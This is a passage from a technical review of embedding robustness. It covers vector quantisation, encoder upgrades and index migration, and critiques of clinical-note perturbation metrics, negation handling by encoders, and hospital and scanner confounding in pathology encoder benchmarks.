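An index can store each coordinate in 8 bits (int8) instead of 32, which makes it four times smaller. *SQLite is Enough. Lexical, Semantic, and Hybrid Search with scrydb* (2026) gives a typical rule for normalised embeddings, which divides the range from −1 to 1 into 255 steps of about 0.008. Rounding to the nearest step causes errors with a standard deviation of about 0.0023, a ninth of the noise at which the toxicity probe collapsed. In 768 dimensions these errors turn an embedding by 3.6 degrees. (The rule in scrydb truncates instead of rounding, so its errors are larger.)

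Binary storage keeps only the sign of each coordinate. If the coordinates follow a normal distribution around zero, the cosine between an embedding and the vector of its signs is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$, an angle of 37 degrees in any large number of dimensions.

*HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compares these formats for 33 encoders on 551 search tasks, scoring the order of the first ten results from 0 to 100 (nDCG@10). On average, int8 lost 1.95 points and binary storage lost 6.50. Binary storage therefore preserves most of the ranking despite turning the vectors by 37 degrees, partly because errors spread over hundreds of coordinates tend to cancel in a dot product.

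Losses in single cases can be much larger than the average. In *Dimension vs. Precision* (2025), int8 caused almost no loss for MiniLM on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, but binary storage made the results unusable. *Balancing hierarchical representation and quantization* (2026) illustrates one reason. A query and several nearby documents can receive identical binary codes, so the codes can't be used to rank those documents. A common solution is to fetch the best 100 candidates with the compressed vectors and then rank them with the original ones. This reduced the average losses in *HAKARI-Bench* to 0.09 points for int8 and 0.93 for binary, but the operator must keep the original vectors.

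Operators also compress the encoder's own weights, which changes every embedding slightly. Duan found that this compression produced median changes in ROC-AUC of −0.002 to −0.006, and no probe scored below 0.70 in any of the 840 tests.

### Retraining the probe

Retraining a probe takes little work if the operator still has the labelled examples. A few hundred may be enough, and the new encoder only has to embed them once. Tsatsos found that probes trained on the successor models scored 0.006 to 0.033 higher in ROC-AUC than transferred probes, so retraining helped even where the old probe still worked. Duan found that retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance.

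Retraining is difficult for people who build their own classifiers on downloaded embeddings such as TESSERA's, because each of them would need the original labels again. Coordination can be slow even within a single company. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that waiting for every dependent model to be retrained often stretches a migration to months or even quarters.

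### Recomputing the index

A search engine stores a vector for every document. The standard way to replace its encoder is to build a second index with the new encoder while the old encoder and index keep answering queries. Search quality doesn't fall during the change, but users don't get the improvement until the new index is ready. According to Zhao and colleagues, building the second index takes days of accelerator time for hundreds of millions of documents and doubles storage until the old index can be deleted.

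They also tested a gradual version. The old index retrieves 50 candidates for each query, the new encoder embeds any it has not already embedded, and the system ranks them by their new vectors. On a million passages, an upgrade from MiniLM-L6 to bge-base raised Recall@10, the share of a query's relevant passages among the first ten results, from 0.8335 to 0.8805. The gradual version came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after embedding 26% of the passages. It made queries slower, since embedding 50 passages took 31 to 187 milliseconds.

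The operator can estimate the cost beforehand. If $m$ queries each bring up $K$ of $N$ passages, the expected share of passages to embed is at most

$$1-\left(1-\frac{K}{N}\right)^m .$$

For 6,980 queries, 50 candidates per query and a million passages, the new encoder would be expected to embed 29% of the passages. The measured share was 25% to 27%, because some passages come up for many queries. On the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the share fell below 4%. But the new encoder must embed the remaining passages before the old index can be retired, so the method postpones the work without reducing it.

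### Mapping new vectors to old ones

An operator can also keep the old index and convert each new query vector into the old coordinates. To learn this conversion, the operator embeds a sample of documents with both encoders. If the columns of $A$ are the old vectors and those of $B$ the new ones, the best rotation $R$ minimises $\lVert A-RB\rVert$. The singular value decomposition $AB^\top=U\Sigma V^\top$ gives $R=UV^\top$.

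In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) fitted such rotations and two more flexible kinds of map to 20,000 pairs. For an upgrade from MiniLM to MPNet on a million texts, mapped queries kept 95% to 99% of the new model's recall, compared with 59% to 72% for unmapped queries. The mapping added less than 10 microseconds per query.

Zhao and colleagues got much worse results. They argue that results should be compared with the old model's, because a mapped query that finds less than the old encoder would have is worse than no upgrade. The table gives Recall@10 for some of their pairs, with a rotation as the map.

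| Upgrade | Old model | New model | New queries mapped to old index |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 to bge-base | 0.834 | 0.881 | 0.412 |
| bge-small to bge-base | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.683 |
| MiniLM-L6 to e5-base | 0.834 | 0.880 | 0.049 |
| bge-base to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.881 | 0.907 | 0.779 |

More flexible maps helped in some cases. For the MiniLM-L6 to e5-base pair, they raised recall from 6% to 64% of the new model's recall. Maps beat the old model in only one of the fifteen pairs, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to the 8B version, and by at most 0.0044.

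Vejendla's figures are hard to reconcile with these. He counted a result as relevant if the new model ranked it among the nearest neighbours. A perfect map would reproduce the old model's query vector and therefore its results, so a score of 99% implies that the two models return almost the same top ten. But in the ten text pairs of Zhao and colleagues, even the old index's first 50 results lacked 11% to 29% of the new model's top ten. The unmapped scores are puzzling too. MiniLM vectors have 384 numbers and MPNet vectors have 768, so one must be padded or projected before their dot product can be calculated. Even then, their coordinates are unrelated, so recall should be near zero.

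Maps between embedding models work better for classification than for search. With a small neural network as the map, Yang and Feng raised the accuracy of their land-cover classifier from 0.061 to 0.917, close to the original 0.937. The converted embeddings had an average cosine of 0.962 with the true ones, an angle of about 16 degrees. But when Yang and Feng used each converted embedding to search for its true counterpart among 1,278 test points, the top result was correct only 28% of the time. A classifier with four classes can tolerate a 16-degree error if most embeddings lie far from its boundaries, but the best candidates in a search may differ by only a degree or two, so the same error can change which one ranks first.

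A high cosine doesn't guarantee accurate classification. At a separate group of sites, the map fitted to the original sites gave a cosine of 0.902 and an accuracy of 0.597. A map fitted within the separate group gave a lower cosine, 0.875, but a higher accuracy, 0.784. The test covered only four sites, and one class made up two thirds of the points, so the size of the accuracy gap is uncertain.

For fine-tuned models, Duan realigned the new activations with the old ones without labels, which repaired all 111 damaged probes in the repair test. However, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* summarises a parallel study that found such realignment closes much of the gap but sometimes does worse than leaving the probe unchanged.

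### Training compatible encoders

Developers who train the new encoder themselves can make it compatible with the old vectors from the start. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) describes how to train an encoder whose vectors can be compared directly with an image collection's old vectors, so that nobody has to recompute them. The training objective includes a compatibility condition, which prevents the new vectors from being arbitrarily rotated relative to the old ones.

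The condition also ties the new encoder to the weaknesses of the old one. Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues (2021), in *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems*, warned that this constraint can significantly reduce the new model's performance. They proposed storing extra information with each item in advance to help a later map convert old vectors into new ones. *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023) makes the same criticism and favours recomputing the collection's vectors while the system runs.

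Later methods try to keep the new encoder's quality. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) trains only an adapter rather than retraining the encoder from scratch. *DEPT* (2026) fine-tunes a search model while keeping its document vectors close to the stored ones, so new queries still work with the old index. *RELAY* (2026) trains a query encoder that can search a mixture of old and new document vectors, and measures retrieval as the new vectors gradually replace the old ones.

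A new model whose vectors are compatible with the old model's can still misclassify cases that the old model classified correctly. These errors are called negative flips, and *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) distinguishes work on preventing them from work on making vectors compatible.

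## Diagnoses predicted from edited clinical notes

Editing a clinical note, unlike replacing an encoder, changes the text itself, and one added word can reverse its meaning. Vijayaraj (2025), in *Embeddings to Diagnosis*, edited notes in four ways and introduced the Latent Diagnosis Flip Rate, meant to measure how often an edit moves a note's embedding across a boundary between diagnoses. However, the published values appear to measure how often a probe and a language model agree. Most of the edits also change what the note means, so a new diagnosis may be correct. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, ran a cleaner test by checking that their rewordings kept the clinical meaning. Language models still changed 7% to 17% of their answers.

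### The notes and the edits

Vijayaraj chose seven diagnoses from DDXPlus, a collection of simulated patients: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, atrial fibrillation, tuberculosis, asthma, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and acid reflux. Language models turned each patient's answers into a clinical note. The paper gives the number of notes as 100 per diagnosis in one place and 100 in total in two others. The smaller number is more likely, because every value for the synthetic notes is a multiple of 1/400, which is consistent with 100 notes for each of four language models. A total of 100 would mean only about 14 notes per diagnosis.

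A program then found the medical terms in each note and edited 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them in one of four ways:

- Masking replaces a term such as "chest pain" with a blank.
- Negation reverses a finding, so that "has chest pain" becomes "no chest pain".
- Synonym replacement swaps a term for an equivalent one, such as "myocardial infarction" for "heart attack".
- Numerical edits raise or lower vital signs and laboratory values by 5% to 15%.

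Language models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the medical model MedGemma 27B, predicted diagnoses from the original and edited notes. Vijayaraj repeated the procedure on 90 real notes from DiReCT, a benchmark built from the hospital records in MIMIC-IV.

### Reducing the embeddings

ClinicalBERT, a frozen encoder trained on clinical text, converted each synthetic note into 768 numbers by averaging the vectors of its tokens. It accepts at most 512 tokens, so Clinical-Longformer processed the real notes, which averaged 870. Some synthetic notes were probably also too long, since those written by two of the four language models averaged 533 and 555 tokens. Edits beyond the limit could not have affected the embedding.

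Vijayaraj then shortened the embeddings with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be embeddings with their mean subtracted. The first principal component is the vector $v$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (v\cdot z_i)^2,$$

the variance along $v$. The second component maximises the same quantity among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. The dot products of an embedding with the first $k$ components are its $k$ new coordinates. Vijayaraj standardised the embeddings, computed the components from the unedited notes and kept enough of them to account for 90% of the variance, usually 30 to 40.

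PCA doesn't use the diagnoses, so the directions it keeps may not be the ones that distinguish them. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) applies PCA to embeddings of patients' medical histories. The first component accounts for 12.1% of the variance and correlates most strongly with age. PCA can also discard the effect of an edit. If adding "no" moves an embedding in a direction along which the unedited notes hardly vary, the shortened embedding will barely change.

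### The probe and the flip rate

The probe is a logistic regression trained on the shortened embeddings of the unedited notes. For an embedding $x$ it computes a score $s_j=w_j\cdot x+b_j$ for each diagnosis $j$ and chooses the highest. If the highest score belongs to diagnosis $j$, the distance to the boundary with another diagnosis $k$ is

$$\frac{s_j-s_k}{\lVert w_j-w_k\rVert}.$$

This is the earlier margin formula with $w_j-w_k$ in place of $w$. Only movement towards a boundary can change the diagnosis, which explains why Vijayaraj found only a weak relationship between how far an edit moved the embeddings and changes in diagnosis.

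The Latent Diagnosis Flip Rate applies the ordinary flip rate to this probe. If $d_0^{(i)}$ is the probe's diagnosis for note $i$ before editing and $d_t^{(i)}$ its diagnosis after a share $t$ of the terms has changed, then

$$\text{LDFR}(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\!\left[d_0^{(i)}\neq d_t^{(i)}\right].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the two diagnoses differ and 0 if they match.

With about 14 notes per diagnosis and 30 to 40 coordinates, a probe can nearly memorise its training notes. Vijayaraj used those same notes as the unedited baseline, so the probe may look less reliable on edited notes partly because it was not trained on them. Testing the probe on new, unedited notes would show how large this effect is.

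### Values that look like agreement

This formula gives a flip rate of 0 for unedited notes, because $d_0$ and $d_t$ are then the same. But the column labelled LDFR starts at 0.9125 for the synthetic notes and falls as the edits increase.

| Edit | Synthetic, 0% | Synthetic, 25% | Synthetic, 100% | Real, 0% | Real, 25% | Real, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.9125 | 0.5525 | 0.3525 | 0.6923 | 0.5187 | 0.4198 |
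| Negation | 0.9125 | 0.8525 | 0.7050 | 0.6945 | 0.4000 | 0.4198 |
| Synonyms | 0.9125 | 0.8750 | 0.7325 | 0.6989 | 0.6879 | 0.6022 |
| Numbers | 0.9125 | 0.8925 | 0.8925 | 0.6923 | 0.6857 | 0.6813 |

The values make sense as the share of notes for which the probe and the language model give the same diagnosis. Vijayaraj describes the table as showing "average agreement with the LLM", and in the conclusion interprets the fall as a sign that the probe no longer follows the language model reliably. Elsewhere in the paper, Vijayaraj treats a high value as a sign of fragility, which fits the formula but not the table.

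These values imply a lower bound on the sum of the probe's and the language model's flip rates, but subtracting them from 1 doesn't give the flip rate. Full masking reduced agreement on the synthetic notes by 56 percentage points. Wherever agreement disappeared, the probe or the language model must have changed its diagnosis, so the sum is at least 56%. For synonyms it is at least 18% on synthetic notes and about 10% on real ones. There is no useful upper bound, because the two still agree if both switch to the same new diagnosis.

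For the real notes, the values at 0% differ slightly between kinds of edit, although the notes should be identical. Perhaps the language models' outputs varied slightly between runs.

### Correlations between diagnoses

Vijayaraj also reports Pearson and Spearman correlations between the probe's diagnoses and those of the language models. Both are 0.944 for unedited synthetic notes. When every term is edited, they fall to 0.317 for masking, 0.702 for negation, 0.692 for synonyms and 0.880 for numbers. The pattern is less regular on the real notes. For example, the correlation rises from 0.264 with 25% of terms masked to 0.338 with 75% masked.

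Diagnoses have no natural order, so the meaning of these correlations is unclear. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman does the same for their ranks. Both require converting the diagnoses to numbers. If asthma is 1, pneumonia 2 and tuberculosis 7, mistaking asthma for tuberculosis counts as a larger error than mistaking it for pneumonia. Numbering the diagnoses differently would change the result. Vijayaraj does not explain the conversion.

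The two correlations are identical in all 40 rows of the results. They would always match if each variable had only two values, such as "correct" and "incorrect", because ranking two values only shifts and rescales them. The values can't be "flipped" and "not flipped", because nothing flips in an unedited note and the correlation would be undefined. With seven numbered diagnoses, the correlations would also match if the probe and the language model each chose every diagnosis equally often, but that is unlikely in all 40 rows. Both columns may also contain the same calculation by mistake.

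Cohen's kappa, which is designed for unordered labels, would be easier to interpret. It corrects for the agreement expected by chance, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If all seven diagnoses are equally common, chance agreement is 1/7, and the values for the synthetic notes correspond to a kappa of 0.90 before editing, 0.24 after full masking and 0.69 after full synonym replacement.

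### The probe and the language models use different representations

Vijayaraj interprets the falling values as instability in the language models' internal reasoning. But GPT-4o mini and the other language models that made the diagnoses did not produce the embeddings, which come from ClinicalBERT or Clinical-Longformer. A point crossing a boundary in ClinicalBERT's space is no evidence that anything similar happened inside GPT-4o mini. Vijayaraj acknowledges that a fixed encoder may not match each model's own representations.

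High agreement on the unedited notes doesn't establish a link either. Two classifiers that are each right 95.5% of the time and make mistakes independently would agree on about 91% of notes, because both usually give the correct diagnosis.

Agreement between the language model and the probe could fall without any embedding crossing a boundary. Suppose someone edits a note to negate every symptom of pneumonia. The language model drops the diagnosis, but ClinicalBERT's embedding barely moves and the probe still predicts pneumonia. The model and the probe then disagree, although the probe's flip rate is 0. For models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, researchers could test the claim much more directly by training the probe on the model's own internal vectors.

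Vijayaraj also reports that as much as 20% to 30% of the variance under masking lies in a single dimension, and calls this a bottleneck. The dimensions named include number 752, so they must be coordinates of the original 768-number embedding, not the 30 to 40 principal components. Language model embeddings commonly have a few coordinates with very large values, so this pattern may reflect ClinicalBERT more than diagnosis.

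### When a diagnosis should change

Masking words in a clinical note removes evidence. In Vijayaraj's constructed example, hiding the words "chest pain" changes the predicted diagnosis from acid reflux to atrial fibrillation. The new diagnosis may be worse, but it is not clear that a doctor who saw only the remaining text should keep the old one. Often the best response would be that the note no longer contains enough information for a diagnosis.

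A stable diagnosis can also hide a failure. In a note from the paper's appendix, masking removed most of the symptoms and medical history of a 57-year-old woman with acid reflux. The language model again diagnosed acid reflux, but it invented a history of hypertension and diabetes. This would count as a success when measured by flip rate, because the diagnosis did not change.

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) tests whether models can distinguish two kinds of brain tumour on scans. When the slices that show the tumour are removed, the correct answer is "unsure", and the study measures how often models give it. It uses the flip rate only for changes in presentation, which should not affect the diagnosis. On one type of scan, such changes altered GPT-5.4's diagnosis for 3.3% to 11.1% of patients.

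Negation makes the problem with the flip rate more obvious, because a model that ignored the word "no" would have a perfect flip rate of 0. Accuracy has the same weakness if researchers still treat the original diagnosis as correct after the edit.

The effect of a numerical edit depends on the quantity. Raising a pulse of 80 by 5% gives 84, which is still normal, but raising a temperature of 37.0 °C by 5% gives 38.9 °C, which is a fever. Agreement and accuracy hardly changed after the numerical edits, so Vijayaraj suggests that the language models make little use of numbers. A simpler explanation for the synthetic notes is that they contained few numbers to edit. Two clinicians who reviewed five of them reported missing vital signs, and the note about the woman with acid reflux contains none.

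Replacing terms with synonyms is the fairest of the four tests because the diagnosis should stay the same. Replacing a quarter of the terms reduced agreement by 3.8 percentage points on the synthetic notes and 1.1 on the real ones, while replacing all of them reduced it by 18 and 9.7 points. These losses are hard to interpret because Vijayaraj did not have clinicians check the edited notes. If some replacements were not true synonyms, part of the loss is justified.

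Vijayaraj anticipates this kind of objection, stating that the edits are deliberate stress tests and "are not meant to preserve meaning". Such tests are a reasonable way to find out whether a system responds to an edit, but calling the response fragile also requires knowing what the right response would have been. Vijayaraj lists expert review of the edited notes as future work.

*SUP-MIMIC* (2026) pairs intensive-care patients who have very similar records but different diagnoses, so a model that never changes its answer fails on these pairs. It also pairs patients who have the same diagnosis despite very different records, to catch models that react to every difference.

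### Rewordings checked for meaning

Alkaeed and colleagues tested only changes that should not affect the answer. They took 200 multiple-choice medical questions and had GPT-4o mini reword each one in ten ways, for example by expanding abbreviations, reordering sentences or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. They told the model not to change negation, timing, severity, doses or numbers.

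They then filtered the 2,000 rewordings with three natural language inference models, which estimate the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept a rewording only if at least two of the models gave a probability of 0.85 or more both that the original implied the rewording and that the rewording implied the original. Checking only whether the original implied the rewording would let through rewordings that omit information. For example, "the patient has fever and chest pain" implies "the patient has chest pain", which leaves out the fever.

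The filter kept 1,776 rewordings. Two language models and a clinician reviewed these independently, and the clinician then rechecked the 23 that the language models rejected. The final set contained 1,761 rewordings, about nine per question.

Alkaeed and colleagues tested sixteen open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the original and reworded questions. On average, 7% to 17% of a question's rewordings changed a model's answer, depending on the model and the question set. On 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording turned a correct answer into a wrong one or the reverse.

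The changes were concentrated in a minority of questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed 7% of its answers on one of the two question sets. If each of nine rewordings had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, about 48% of the questions would have at least one change. But the model switched between correct and wrong answers on only 20% of them. That figure excludes questions where it switched only between wrong answers, but these probably explain little of the gap, because the model answered 80% of the original questions correctly. More likely, the model was close to undecided on some questions, and almost any rewording could change its answer.

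Reframing the question had the largest effect, while expanding abbreviations or switching between active and passive voice had less. Medical training did not reliably make a model's answers more stable. In fourteen comparisons between a medical model and its general counterpart, only one difference in stability was statistically significant, and in that case the medical model was less stable. With fourteen comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

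Part of the instability came from compressing the models to 4 bits to save memory. At 16 bits, Llama 3.1 8B changed 3% of its answers instead of 7%, although the difference was smaller for most models. The test also required models to answer immediately, so it does not show how they behave when they can reason first. It used exam questions, which are tidier than clinical notes.

These results concern the language models' final answers and do not show how far the rewordings moved an embedding. They do show that the answers are still unstable when most of the doubt about whether the meaning changed is removed. The remaining doubt comes mainly from relying on a single clinician.

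### Why similarity misses negation

Checking a rewording by comparing its embedding with the original's would take much less work than this procedure. Alkaeed and colleagues rejected that option because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can get a high similarity score. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) gives the same warning about "evidence of tumour" and "no evidence of tumour".

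Earlier encoders also had this problem. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, used six models to compare sentences with their negations and with sentences that experts had judged very similar in meaning. In all six models, the negations had the higher average cosine. In one model, the average was 0.967 for the negations and 0.706 for the similar sentences. The test used only 13 negated pairs, so it doesn't estimate the difference precisely.

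Newer general-purpose encoders also handle negation poorly. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Across nine encoders, the sentence's cosine similarity was 0.82 to 0.95 with a close paraphrase and 0.93 to 0.97 with its own negation. In a larger test, sentences that people had rated as nearly equivalent were closer to each other than to a negation 77% of the time. Negation therefore affected the embeddings, but less than topic and wording did.

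A paraphrase may replace most of the words in a sentence, while a negation often adds only one. In a small study, Frias (2026, *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*) found that cosine similarity mainly follows shared wording, although the best encoders did distinguish paraphrases from reversals when both shared equally many words with the original. Averaging token vectors probably makes the problem worse in long notes. If "no" changed only its own token's vector in a 410-token note, the average would move by 1/410 of that change. In practice, the encoder also adjusts the vectors of surrounding tokens, so the average moves more than this.

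Natural language inference models have an advantage over cosine similarity because they process both texts together and can compare "has" with "denies" directly. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings, each computed from one text alone.

A high cosine still doesn't prove that the embedding lacks the information. Take two normalised embeddings that differ only along one axis, where a symptom's presence is $+a$ and its absence is $-a$. Their cosine similarity is

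$$1-2a^2.$$

With $a=0.1$ this is 0.98, so the two embeddings look nearly identical. But a probe that puts all its weight on that axis separates them perfectly, with a margin of 0.1 on each side.

*No means ‘No’* claims that three biomedical encoders failed to understand negation, but this is too strong for its evidence. It reports cosines of about 0.99 between sentences and their negations. That corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, which is more than enough to cross the margin of 0.05 in the earlier worked example. If these encoders place all their embeddings close together, unrelated sentences may be no further apart than a sentence and its negation.

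*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) measured the effect of "not" in a model that embeds both images and text. Adding the word moved a text's embedding by 31% of its length. For a normalised embedding, that is a turn of about 18 degrees, or a cosine of 0.95 between the original and the negated version. The shifts for different concepts pointed in fairly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.62 between them. The study concludes that the embedding contains the negation but that the similarity score uses it poorly.

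This holds more for some encoders than for others. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that the text embeddings of a chest X-ray model hardly distinguished "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) from "no pleural effusion". Further training on pairs of opposite statements separated their embeddings into clear clusters.

Systems that rank by similarity alone are the most vulnerable. *Negation is Not Semantic* (2026) describes a search for biomedical articles that contradict a given claim. A complex embedding-based method reached a mean reciprocal rank of only 0.023, roughly equivalent to always ranking the first correct article 43rd.

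## Tissue images from different hospitals and scanners

Scanning a slide of tissue on another machine changes the image but not the disease. If the predicted diagnosis also changes, at least one of the two predictions is wrong, so tissue images allow a cleaner test than edited clinical notes. Researchers have found traces of the hospital or scanner in the embeddings of every tissue encoder they tested, and in some encoders these traces are stronger than the difference between tumour and normal tissue. Fine-tuning methods from 2026 remove much of this effect, but it is less certain that they make diagnoses more reliable.

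### What staining and scanning change

Tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories stain thin sections of it for examination. The most common stain, haematoxylin and eosin, turns cell nuclei purple and most other structures pink. The exact colours depend on how the laboratory preserved the tissue, how thickly it cut the section and which batch of stain it used. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* that scanners add variation because they differ in colour response, resolution, compression and image processing.

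A scanned slide is too large for an encoder to process whole, so software cuts it into small square tiles. A frozen encoder converts each tile into an embedding, and a probe can classify the tiles one by one. To classify a whole slide, a small network usually takes a weighted average of the tile embeddings and passes it to a linear classifier.

Most tissue encoders learn recurring patterns from unlabelled tiles. The shade of purple produced by a laboratory's stain recurs as reliably as the shape of a gland, so the embedding encodes both. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, trained logistic regressions on embeddings of 2,000 tiles from five sources, mostly hospitals and tissue banks. With the encoder Phikon-v2, the regressions identified the source of 99% of tiles but the type of cancer in only 83%. With UNI,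 another widely used encoder, the figures were 96% and 71%.

The scanner may account for much of this. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon, a public collection of lymph-node images from five Dutch centres. Tiles from the three centres that used the same model of scanner formed a single cluster, while tiles from the other two, which each used a different scanner, formed separate clusters. With only five centres, this pattern could be a coincidence.

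### The hospital as a shortcut

A trace of the hospital does little harm if it is unrelated to the diagnosis in the training data. But if most of the tumours come from a specialist cancer centre and most of the normal tissue from a general hospital, a classifier can label the training images well by recognising the cancer centre's stain. Researchers call this shortcut learning, which means relying on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real link to it.

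A simple model shows when the shortcut causes errors. Suppose that one coordinate of the embedding is $+a$ for tumour and $-a$ for normal tissue, another is $+h$ for hospital A and $-h$ for hospital B, and the rest are the same for every tile. If all the tumours in the training data come from A and all the normal tissue from B, a linear probe learns weights proportional to $(a,h)$. A tumour tile from hospital B lies at $(a,-h)$, so its score is proportional to

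$$a^2-h^2 .$$

The probe mislabels the tile whenever $h>a$, even though the first coordinate identifies the tumour perfectly.

Even partial overlap between hospital and diagnosis can cause errors. Let $V$ be the correlation between them, from 0 (independent) to 1 (complete overlap), with equal numbers of tiles from each hospital and class. For a classifier that chooses the class with the nearer average embedding, the score becomes proportional to $a^2-Vh^2$. With $a=0.3$ and $h=0.5$, errors begin at $V=0.36$. Logistic regression can do better when $V<1$, because the training data then contain exceptions which show that the hospital does not determine the diagnosis.

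De Jong and colleagues found signs of the same problem in nearest-neighbour classification. For misclassified tiles of breast and colon cancer, they checked where the neighbours with the wrong label came from. If the source had no influence, one in five of these neighbours would come from the same source as the tile. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest wrong-label neighbours did.

### The Robustness Index

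The Robustness Index measures whether tissue type or hospital has more influence on which tiles lie close together. It has two forms, which are easy to confuse. Take a tumour tile from hospital A whose ten nearest neighbours are as follows:

| Neighbour's tissue | Neighbour's hospital | Abbreviation | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour | A | SS (same tissue, same hospital) | 5 |
| Tumour | B | SO (same tissue, other hospital) | 3 |
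| Normal | A | OS (other tissue, same hospital) | 1 |
| Normal | B | OO (other tissue, other hospital) | 1 |

In the first form, which de Jong and colleagues introduced in January 2025, the index is the number of neighbours with the same tissue type divided by the number from the same hospital, with both totals added up over all tiles:

$$R=\frac{SS+SO}{SS+OS}.$$

For the tile above, this is $8/6\approx 1.33$. Values above 1 mean that tissue type has more influence than the hospital.

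Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, presented PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 medical centres. Its version of the index uses only the neighbours that match the tile in exactly one respect:

$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}.$$

For the same tile, this gives $3/4=0.75$. The value always lies between 0 and 1.

Given the same neighbours, both forms show the same influence to be stronger, because $R$ exceeds 1 exactly when $RI$ exceeds 0.5. But neighbours that match in both respects bring $R$ closer to 1. With 45 such neighbours instead of 5, $R$ falls to $48/46\approx 1.04$, while $RI$ stays at 0.75. De Jong and colleagues used 50 neighbours per tile, so $R$ can be near 1 even when one influence is clearly stronger.

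$R$ would stay finite even if the embeddings reflected only biology, because some neighbours would come from the same hospital by chance. The paper incorrectly states that $R$ would approach infinity in that case. In its data, each cancer type came from four sources on average, so a perfect encoder with no trace of the source would score about 4. Of the ten encoders tested, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI scored 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74.

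*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the PathoROB scores of 20 encoders ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. An encoder's average score can hide a near-total failure on one dataset. Filiot and colleagues measured an average of 0.469 for Phikon-v2, with scores of 0.768 on oesophageal tissue, 0.619 on several types of cancer and 0.019 on Camelyon. On Camelyon, about 98% of the neighbours that counted towards the score showed the wrong tissue and came from the same hospital.

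### The Cross-confounder Robustness Margin

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in the PathoROB index. The index doesn't account for how far away the neighbours are. It gives one score for the whole dataset, so it doesn't show which tiles are vulnerable. It also leaves out tiles with no SO or OS neighbours among their nearest few.

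On Camelyon, the index excluded most tiles. Grisi and colleagues compared each of 20,400 tiles from two of the hospitals with its 11 nearest neighbours from other slides. A neighbour is informative only if it matches the tile in tissue or hospital but not both. Most tiles had no informative neighbour among the 11, and the first one typically appeared at about rank 149. Only 10% to 46% of the tiles contributed to the index, depending on the encoder, so the index scored different encoders on different tiles.

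The Cross-confounder Robustness Margin (CRoMa) searches outward from each tile until it has found enough neighbours of both kinds. (A confounder is an irrelevant factor, here the hospital, that may coincide with the diagnosis.) Let $d^{SO}$ be the mean cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, from tile $i$ to its five nearest SO tiles, and $d^{OS}$ the same for its five nearest OS tiles. Then

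$$\text{CRoMa}(i)=\frac{d^{OS}-d^{SO}}{d^{OS}+d^{SO}} .$$

A positive CRoMa means that the same tissue from another hospital is closer than different tissue from the same hospital. Computing CRoMa requires no classifier, and despite its name, it is not the distance to a classifier's boundary. Multiplying all distances by the same number does not change it, so an encoder does not score better just because its embeddings are closer together.

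In the model with two coordinates, the cosine distance between a tumour tile and the same tissue from the other hospital is $2h^2$, and the distance to normal tissue from the same hospital is $2a^2$. CRoMa is therefore

$$\frac{a^2-h^2}{a^2+h^2},$$

which is $-0.47$ for $a=0.3$ and $h=0.5$. It is negative in exactly the cases where a probe trained with complete overlap mislabels a tumour from the other hospital. Real embeddings vary in many more ways, but this explains why CRoMa should predict how easily a probe learns the shortcut.

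### Results for twenty encoders

Grisi and colleagues computed CRoMa for 20 tissue encoders on Camelyon. The median tile's value ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13 encoders and negative for seven. The table shows some of these encoders and DINOv2-B, a general image encoder that the researchers included for comparison.

| Encoder | Median CRoMa | Tiles at or below 0 | Mean of the worst tenth | Tiles counted by the older index |
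|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.20 | 12.9% | −0.11 | 31.4% |
| CONCH | 0.20 | 22.5% | −0.20 | 35.9% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.19 | 9.2% | −0.07 | 38.3% |
| Midnight-12k | 0.11 | 35.4% | −0.35 | 19.8% |
| H-optimus-1 | 0.08 | 21.9% | −0.14 | 17.2% |
| UNI | −0.03 | 65.1% | −0.22 | 9.6% |
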